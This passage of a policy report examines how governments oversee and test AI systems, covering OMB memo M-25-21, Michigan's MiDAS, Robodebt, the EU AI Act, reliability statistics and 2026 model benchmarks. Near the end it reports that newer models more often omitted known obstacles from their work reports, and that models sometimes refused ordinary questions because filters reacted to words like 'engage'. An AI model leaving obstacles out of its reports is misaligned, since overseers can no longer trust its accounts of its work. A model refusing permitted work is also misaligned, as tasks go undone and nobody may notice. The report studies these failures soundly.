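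Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harm and for changes in the system or its surroundings. It must also train operators, collect feedback and provide "suitable" human oversight. People harmed by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

Oversight can come after the action. The memo gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and cannot practically wait for approval. It calls for a fail-safe where practicable. An agency could therefore let software stop a benefit payment and have a person review the case only if the recipient complains.

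Like the Pentagon's weapons directive, M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate, but the comparison with the existing process at least gives the signing official a baseline.

### Waivers, pilots and exclusions

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. These conditions are much stricter than the Pentagon's one-sentence waiver for autonomous weapons, but the officer who grants the waivers is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

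Agencies can add their own limits. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. But MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised Department of Homeland Security directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of the department's internal AI requirements, including prohibitions. One of these forbids relying solely on AI for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. A waiver must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but M-25-21 contains no such prohibition, so only other laws could prevent the department from waiving it.

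Small, short pilot programs are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, which have their own policies, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the high-impact rules. The memo also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, which is odd for benefits because a simple rule can do as much damage as a neural network.

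M-25-21 still seems to be in force. OMB listed no replacement among its memoranda in early July 2026, and OPM was applying M-25-21 in late August. A September order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but they do not have to reissue older documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

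### What agencies had done by the 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place or stop using the systems. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that M-25-21 kept the testing, assessments and monitoring that a Biden-era memo had required, so agencies had had about two years to prepare. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had done and compared several of the answers with their public inventories of AI uses.

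| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
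| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Had not posted updated inventories |

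The best sign that the deadline changed anything is that Veterans Affairs pulled back four systems. A completed inventory field is weaker evidence, because it records only that the agency says it tested a system, not how the system performed. The most worrying gap was at Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by matching their photographs against a database. The department was in a partial shutdown at the time, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

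Some relabelling was reasonable. The two Energy uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that would rarely be the principal basis for anything important. Still, FedScoop reports that only 12% of the roughly 3,600 uses agencies disclosed for 2025 were high-impact. Agencies ruled that another 110 were not high-impact, even though the memo presumes that uses of their kind are. That is about one for every four uses that kept the label.

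Agencies hardly ever used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, where the chief AI officer had waived independent review of a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not need the waiver because it did not class the tool as high-impact. An agency has little reason to ask for a waiver if it can decide that a use is not high-impact, since that decision exempts the use from all the practices.

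The public inventories are also incomplete. They leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and in March 2026 GAO found that 65 of the 126 active AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) were too sensitive to report or were exempt research. GAO (2026) reported in May that the Small Business Administration had not published its first inventory until that March. Agency officials could not determine the reason for the delay, citing staff turnover and missing records. The agency had paused nearly all its AI work by then, so the immediate risk was small.

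ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) describes the most informative check, in which the Treasury's inspector general for tax asked for the records of five high-impact systems that help the IRS select its workload. Two had no impact assessment, and the other three had assessments that predated M-25-21. Four had no record of data-quality testing, though staff said they had checked the data. All five draw on a data warehouse that, according to its web page, should not be relied on in place of the source systems for operational decisions. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November, seven months after the deadline for switching off non-compliant systems.

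### Michigan's MiDAS system

A failure similar to missing data checks led Michigan to penalize tens of thousands of people. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In many cases, MiDAS made the fraud finding with no staff involved.

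The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The 93% error rate that many accounts give comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017).

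The agency often misread wage records by spreading a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across every week. Suppose a woman has no job for the first six weeks of a quarter and claims benefits, then earns $1,000 a week for the remaining seven. Her employer reports $7,000 for the quarter, which averages about $538 a week over 13 weeks. She then appears to have been working during the six weeks when she correctly reported no wages, so her honest claim looks like fraud.

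Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 of the cases that had involved staff. This kind of averaging was the reason for 72% of the reversals. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages. Some people who had cheated may therefore have had their findings reversed too. The reversal rate measures how often the evidence failed to support the finding, which may differ from how often the person was innocent.

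In the table, the error rate is about half as high for cases that investigators handled. The investigators may have helped, but those cases may also have been different from the start. An error rate of 44% is still terrible for decisions that involved a trained person. An investigator who looks at the same averaged wages as the computer is likely to make the same mistake.

Appeals did not reveal the problem either. They had resolved only 4,955 of the period's fraud cases, about 7%. M-25-21 requires a chance to appeal, but an agency that relied on appeals to find its errors could keep making them for years.

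A trial on real claims, before the state imposed any penalties, would have caught the fault. The agency could have taken 100 people whom MiDAS flagged, asked their employers for weekly payroll records and asked the claimants for an explanation. If the trial had gone like the later review, about 85 of the findings would have proved wrong. Employers were often slow to cooperate, but getting 100 records is much easier than reopening 60,000 cases. M-25-21's requirement to test for real-world outcomes calls for a trial of this kind. The software would have passed a narrower test of whether it calculated the averages correctly.

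An impact assessment might have revealed the fault even sooner, since a quarterly total cannot show what somebody earned in a particular week. But M-25-21 would not have required an assessment here. It does not apply to state agencies, and a federal agency with a similar system could argue that a program following human-written rules is not AI.

Michigan stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action alleging that it had seized people's property without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). About 3,200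 people joined the suit, Bridge Michigan reported when a judge gave the settlement final approval.

### Robodebt and unlawful rules

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar shortcut, but it illustrates a different problem, a legal one. In the late 2010s, the Australian government compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If a person did not supply payslips, the software could divide the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and calculate a debt from the average. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so an average alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded this in the Federal Court in 2019 and in 2020 promised to refund about 470,000 debts. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the problem before the scheme began.

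The debts would have been unlawful even if the software had done every division correctly and a trial had found the averages close to people's real earnings in 99% of cases, because the government had no legal basis for relying on averages. Reliability therefore isn't enough to make a system ready. Somebody also has to check that the rule it applies is lawful. M-25-21 reminds agencies to obey the law, and its impact assessment covers civil rights, but its minimum practices don't include a general legal review, whereas the Pentagon requires lawyers to review an autonomous weapon twice.

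### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats many government uses of AI as "high-risk", including systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, and various uses in policing, migration and the courts. The Act exempts some of these systems if they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because they only do preparatory work. Material influence is easier to establish than the American test, under which the AI's output must be the principal basis for the decision. If a caseworker only glances at a file after reading an AI score, it would therefore be harder to keep the system out of the European rules than the American ones.

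The Act's human-oversight duty is also more specific. A supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The public body using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can drop this rule in policing and migration.

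The Act is about as vague on accuracy as M-25-21. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the supplier must state its accuracy in the instructions. A benefits office could compare that figure with its own results, but the Act sets no minimum. The Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses. Its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so a European system like MiDAS might not be covered either.

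The Act is binding law, while M-25-21 is an instruction within the executive branch that gives the public no rights. The Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and it lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions based on its output. The 2024 text applied most of these duties from August 2, 2026, and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already had comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as benefits and policing to December 2027 at the latest, so a public body cannot rely on the 2024 text alone for its deadline.

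## How many trials does it take to show that a system is reliable?

None of the Pentagon's weapons directive, the US civilian rules and the EU's AI Act sets a maximum error rate. An official who has to sign off on a system could still choose one, such as one serious mistake in 1,000 uses, and ask for evidence that the system meets it. A little algebra gives the number of trials needed, but it is harder to judge how much those trials show, because the algebra depends on assumptions that often fail in government work.

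### The rule of three

Suppose a drone's recognition software goes through n independent trials without a mistake. If it fails with probability p each time, its chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and its chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)^n. The worse the software, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the point where a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

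(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the software fails no more than about once in 100 uses.

A single failure raises the limit. The testers now have to include the chance of exactly one failure, which could have come in any of the n trials:

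(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The solution is about 4.74/n, so supporting the same claim takes 58% more trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

In practice, software has to be much better than its target to pass. Software with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. Testers should decide before they start how many trials to run and what to do about a failure. If they restart the count after each failure until they get a run without one, they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

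The same formula shows that bad systems can be caught in few trials, so a trial far too small to justify letting a system act alone can still justify stopping it. Software that fails one time in ten has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 29 trials. Michigan later reversed 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself, so checking two random findings would have had about a 98% chance of turning up a bad one.

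### Long tasks and rare targets

A low error rate per action can still produce a high error rate per task. Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps to plan a supply convoy and gets each step right 99% of the time. If any error spoils the plan and errors are independent, the agent produces a correct plan with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. To get 95% of its plans right, it needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/50) on each step, or about 99.9%, which means eliminating about nine out of ten errors.

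Testers could count either steps or whole plans. It takes about 3,000 error-free steps to show 99.9% reliability per step, and 59 error-free plans, which contain about the same number of steps, to show 95% reliability per plan. Testing whole plans is better because it doesn't assume that errors within a plan are independent. A real agent might notice a wrong fuel figure and correct it ten steps later, so it could do better than 60%. But a step that is easy when testers supply the right inputs may be harder at the end of a long job.

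When targets are rare, even an accurate system can produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, 100 of which are real targets, and its software correctly classifies 99% of targets and 99% of other objects. It flags 99 of the 100 targets, but also 1% of the other 9,900 objects, which is another 99. Half of the objects it flags are not targets, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. The network agent had the same problem on its quiet weekend, when very few machines were infected.

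This would not show up in a test with equal numbers of targets and harmless objects. Given 5,000 of each, the software would flag 4,950 targets and 50 harmless objects, so 99% of its flags would be right. To reach 99% in the field, it could raise only one false alarm among the 9,900 harmless objects. By the rule of three, showing that its false-alarm rate is that low would take a test on nearly 30,000 harmless objects with no false alarms.

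### When failures must be extremely rare

Some systems need failure rates far below one in 10,000. Rules for civil airliners call for less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

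In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, so testers watching one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

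Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear, track how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experiment they discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. But each remaining bug tends to show up more rarely than the last. If the fitted trend held, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

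The second shortcut is to run three separately written programs and let them vote. If each fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts, according to Butler and Finelli. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the others are more likely to fail too. A later review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity*, finds clear evidence that separate versions improve reliability somewhat, but the size of the gain is in dispute.

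Butler and Finelli were mostly concerned with systems like flight controls, which process about ten inputs a second. Their figures are much less discouraging for slow systems. If a system makes one decision a day and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes about 1.3 years. That still requires more than 400 million test cases, and a person or program has to check every answer. This may be feasible for a program that controls a valve, but for a model that summarizes intelligence reports, checking the answers would take far longer than running the tests.

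Civil aviation's software guidance at the time set no numerical error rate because the available methods could not establish one with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounted to requiring a very low failure rate and then certifying software on evidence that could not demonstrate it. Some engineers have used the same mathematics to defend the guidance, arguing that nobody should demand a number that testing cannot support. But without a number, an official cannot tell how far the evidence falls short.

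### Driverless cars

Most government systems don't need to meet aviation's standards. Driverless cars are a closer comparison because they compete with ordinary human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, applied the formula to US roads, where crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support different claims with 95% confidence:

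| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Smaller improvements are even harder to detect, and showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. With only 50% confidence, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough to support the first claim.

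Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that testers should count crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and air bags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal, so about a million miles might be enough. Counting crashes is a sensible way to get evidence sooner, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a person's, which testers cannot confirm without waiting for deaths to occur.

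Driverless cars have now covered roughly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo, which runs taxis in several US cities, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. But Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. Tucson.com's *Data* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after being struck by an oncoming car. The benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so even one raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

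The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common and Waymo's advantage is large. In a June update from Waymo (2026), Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan says the company now drives enough to compare its crash rates directly with those of human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million driverless miles and found an overall crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

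Much of this evidence came from cars that were already carrying the public. Kalra and Paddock had expected some uncertainty to remain when public use began, so they recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as they learned more. Waiting for near-certainty also has a downside. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) describes a later RAND study that estimated the lives that would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect vehicles. Hegseth makes a similar case for adopting military AI quickly. Both arguments require the new system to be better than what it replaces, and early trials can at least rule out one that is much worse.

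### Assumptions that fail in government work

An agency would struggle to copy Waymo's approach, partly because trials are evidence only about conditions like those in the trials. Littlewood and Strigini said in 1993 that engineers could not use a program's measured reliability in one environment to calculate its reliability in another. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in cities without much snow. Tucson.com reports that the company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how it operated around construction sites. Its cars were not ready for that setting even after more than 200 million miles of driving. A benefits agency can do better than most by testing on a random sample of last month's claims, but a recession or a change in the law would soon make the sample out of date.

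Opponents look for the cases that a system gets wrong. Suppose a certain camouflage pattern always fools a drone's software, and one vehicle in 10,000 has that pattern. A test on random vehicles would find a failure rate of about one in 10,000. If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every vehicle, the failure rate in the next battle could approach 100%. People who cheat a benefits system can learn its weak points in the same way. Testers should hire skilled attackers to look for weaknesses, but 3,000 failed attacks would not show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, because the next attacker may try something that none of the testers thought of.

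The trials also have to be independent. If testers photograph 100 tanks from 30 angles each, they have 3,000 images, but software that misses a tank from one angle will probably miss it from the next. The images may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, so a perfect score may only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3%, not below 0.1%.

Copies of one model can also fail together when they are in use. Suppose an army repeatedly launches 1,000 identical drones, each with a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an average of one drone per launch attacks the wrong thing. If the failures all come from one rare kind of weather, 999 launches might go perfectly and then every drone might attack the wrong thing in the same hour. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but the second could be a catastrophe. Tired young soldiers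 make mistakes too, but a thousand of them are unlikely to make the same one at once. A second copy of a model is also a poor check on the first, because both can fail in the same situations. Even the 27 different programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Wartime data are also scarce because weapons, unlike cars, are not in routine daily use. If every trial destroyed a $100,000 drone, 2,995 trials would cost about $300 million. Combat provides real cases, but they are not a random sample, and investigators may never learn whether a burnt-out vehicle was the right target. Militaries can sometimes accept less reliability than airlines. Littlewood and Strigini explain that simple, conservative designs are the safest against their own faults, but protection from an enemy depends largely on sophisticated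 technology. Showing that a system meets a lower standard would take fewer trials, but the commander would have to accept more failures.

Simulation makes it practical to run many more trials. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their earlier paper, acknowledges that faster, cheaper computers had made very extensive testing feasible. As the number of trials grows, they argue, other doubts become more important, such as whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are trustworthy. For example, if a simulator models smoke inaccurately, even a million simulated attacks are poor evidence of how a drone will perform over a burning town.

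Updating a system weakens the evidence from trials of earlier versions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair could do. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without the repair causing a failure. The problem is worse for language models because a new version may behave differently on almost any input.

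Suppose an agency can run 20 realistic trials a day and its supplier replaces the model every 60 days. The agency gets 1,200 trials of each version, so even if the model passes them all, the agency can't rule out a failure rate of one in 500. It could keep the old version for longer, but it would miss improvements and security fixes. It could also run the same tests on both versions and compare the results, which would catch some new faults but not those the tests don't cover. When Waymo moved its driving system to a new model of car in July 2026, it put a specialist back in the vehicle while it checked that the system was ready to drive without one.

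### How far prior evidence goes

One reply is that testers rarely start without any evidence. They may know how the developers built the system, how earlier versions performed and how well each part works by itself. A structured argument such as a safety case can combine this knowledge with test results, so the agency needs fewer trials. Bayesian statistics can be used to calculate how many fewer. Before testing, the assessor gives each possible failure rate a probability, called a prior, and then updates it after each trial.

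If the assessor considers every failure rate equally likely at first, the Bayesian result is almost the same as that of the rule of three: it takes 2,994 clean trials to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the assessor judges that experience with an earlier version is equivalent to 2,000 clean trials of the new one, the agency needs only 994 more. If the versions differ so much that the experience is equivalent to only 200 trials, it needs 2,794. The reduction depends on how similar the assessor thinks the versions are, and 994 trials may be too few to reveal a mistake in that judgment.

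For very low failure rates, the prior has to do almost all the work. In the simplest case that Littlewood and Strigini consider, a system that has already run for T hours without failing will survive another t hours with probability

(b + T) / (b + T + t)

where b is the prior evidence, expressed as hours of running without failure. With no prior evidence, a system that has passed a 1,000-hour test has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours. For a 50% chance of another million hours after the same test, b would have to be 999,000. The assessor would need to believe nearly the whole claim before the test began.

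A developer's good record adds less confidence in its next product than one might expect. If a developer's last n products all met their target, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the next one's chance of success as (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming that it resembles the others and that the assessor began with no opinion. After ten successes, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of missing the target. They conclude that a good record and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either does alone, but not dramatically more.

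In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini saw more promise in evidence that a program has no faults. A program without faults will never have a software failure, however long it runs, so careful design and mathematical proof can support reliability claims that testing can't. Freedom from faults is plausible for a nuclear protection system, which can in principle be a few lines of code, but not for a large language model, which makes mistakes in ordinary use.

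They also denied setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000, on the reliability engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. If an agency wants to show a failure rate of one in 1,000, good prior evidence might cut the trials it needs by two-thirds. If it wants to show a rate of one in a million, a conclusion based on a few thousand trials and a favourable prior would depend almost entirely on the prior.

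Engineers can also design a system's surroundings so that its software can be less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety analysis can never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need more safety must get it from separate mechanisms. An agency could similarly put a simple, separate block on its network agent so that it cannot disconnect the servers that issue benefits. Somebody would then usually lose an afternoon to a wrong disconnection, and the agency might reasonably accept one in 1,000. At 20 realistic trials a day, the agency could finish 2,995 in about five months, provided the agent made no mistakes and the supplier didn't change the model.

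## How reliable are current models when nobody checks their work?

A frontier model's best results are a poor guide to how it performs when nobody checks its work. A model can solve a research problem in mathematics and then miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. In 2026 several research groups measured this kind of unevenness by giving models each job several times and counting the jobs they got right every time.

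### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One task is to count the mugs without steam at the front of a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the test shows whether a model can repeat a success and cope with a small change.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With four attempts at each family of questions, they always got at least one right. But they got all four right only 85.8% of the time on average, and the best of them did so 92.4% of the time. Among all 18 models, the widest gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

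For the leading models, most of the drop comes from small errors adding up, as they do over a long task. If a model gets 3% of answers wrong and its errors are independent, it gives four right answers in a row only about 89% of the time.

The true error rate on easy government work could be well below 3%. Kelly and colleagues started each family of questions from one that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had got wrong at least once in four tries. The test is therefore more useful for showing where errors happen than for estimating how often. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. An agency that wants a model to read photographs of payslips has more reason to worry about errors than one that gives it typed records.

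### Longer tasks

Humanity's First Exam has only single questions, with no tools and no series of steps. Tests of longer work show a similar gap. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate, for example, how a structure carries a load. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro by having it play out 119 positions in xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

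| Test | Model | Succeeds at least once | Succeeds every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, four tries (Kelly and colleagues) | Average of the top five | 100% | 85.8% |
| Engineering code, three tries (*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*) | Claude Opus 5 | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Xiangqi, three tries (*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.7% | 5.9% |

Claude would look nearly perfect to an engineer who ran it three times and kept the best program, but not to an agency that used its first output. These tests are small, however, and the score for succeeding every time is especially unstable. When the xiangqi researchers repeatedly picked 10 positions at random, Gemini's score was zero about half the time. An agency that tries a model on 10 of its own cases could easily get a misleading result.

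Counting successes also misses some of what an agency needs to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. The Princeton team used twelve measures to assess 15 models on two sets of agent tasks. One measures whether an agent's results repeat. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its score for that task is

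(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Consistent failure scores well because an agency can plan around it by giving the task to a person. Planning is much harder when the agent fails one time in five.

Other measures cover what happens when a tool times out, a database returns its fields in a different order, or somebody rephrases an instruction. The team also compared each agent's stated confidence with how often it was right. This matters for unsupervised work because an agent that can tell when it is probably wrong can set the case aside for a person. A separate safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule, such as one against exposing personal data, with how serious the breach is. Rabanser and colleagues kept this score out of the overall average because averaging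 could hide a catastrophe in 1% of cases if the agent behaved well in the other 99%.

They found that overall reliability had barely improved over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy had risen. All the leading developers had similar results. An agent's overall score drops if it reaches the right answer by a different route or at a different cost each time, which a buyer might not care about. An auditor would want the steps to be repeatable, but a claimant mostly wants the right payment. The team did not test deliberate attacks. The paper dates from February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

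### Research tasks at OpenAI

More recent figures come from real work inside an AI company. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

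Success rates varied a lot by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A manager who knew only the 46% average would trust the agents too little to monitor training runs and too much to write that code.

OpenAI warned that part of its agents' improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). People who use agents every day learn which tasks the agents do well, so an agency that assigned its agents a whole category of work, including the hard cases, might get a lower success rate. The agency should also check whether tasks count as successes when a person had to step in. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful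 tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

A tool can fail at half of its long tasks and still be very valuable to someone who can spot the failures. In an internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Some also complained of low-quality output that needed close review. These researchers are experts reviewing work in their own field, which is much safer than letting an agent act on a government network with nobody checking its work.

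Reading an agent's own account of its work is not an adequate substitute for this kind of review. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models, released in November, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. If an agent could not open a tenth of the files in a benefits review and didn't mention it, an official who read only the summary would think the review was complete.

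### Knowledge of military rules

Claude Opus 5's engineering code can be judged by whether it works. Military tests are harder to design because many decisions have no agreed right answer. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether models know the rules. Its 519 multiple-choice questions are based on passages from three sources, which cover the law of war, the rules of engagement (which govern when troops may use force) and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote the questions, and people then checked them.

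Johns and colleagues tested 21 models and published average scores for 20 of them, ranging from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Most were small or already old. The newer ones included GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, but the list includes none of the large models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026.

In one question, a unit expects an attack to kill 15 civilians, and intelligence officers consider the military advantage significant. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander would have to decide.

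The scores are also close together. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models on the list, got 89.6%, and GPT-5 Mini did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o. The test can probably identify a model that doesn't know the rules, but it is little help in judging which of two good models is safer. Johns and colleagues warn against treating a high score as a sign that a model is ready for autonomous use, because the test leaves out long-range planning, unreliable sensors and deception.

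Even the model that refused most often declined only 1.7% of the questions, and some refusals seemed to come from safety filters reacting to words like "engage". A refusal is mostly a nuisance when a person is using the model, but when the model is working alone, the job doesn't get done and there may be nobody to notice.

Tests with serving personnel can be closer to real work, but they are sometimes tiny. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave ten questions about the basics of radio waves and antennas to four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and to an AI system that could look up the relevant manual. The system matched the human score of eight out of ten and finished in 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. With only ten questions, a score of eight is compatible with a true accuracy of about 44% to 97%. The result is enough to justify a larger trial, and Dantas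 and colleagues present it that way.

The Brazilian test also shows why some military users may be slow to benefit from advances in the best models. The analysts cannot send classified images to an outside data centre, which rules out models that run in OpenAI's cloud, however good they are. The researchers therefore ran small, freely available models, such as Qwen 2.5, on a laptop.

### Plans made with poor information

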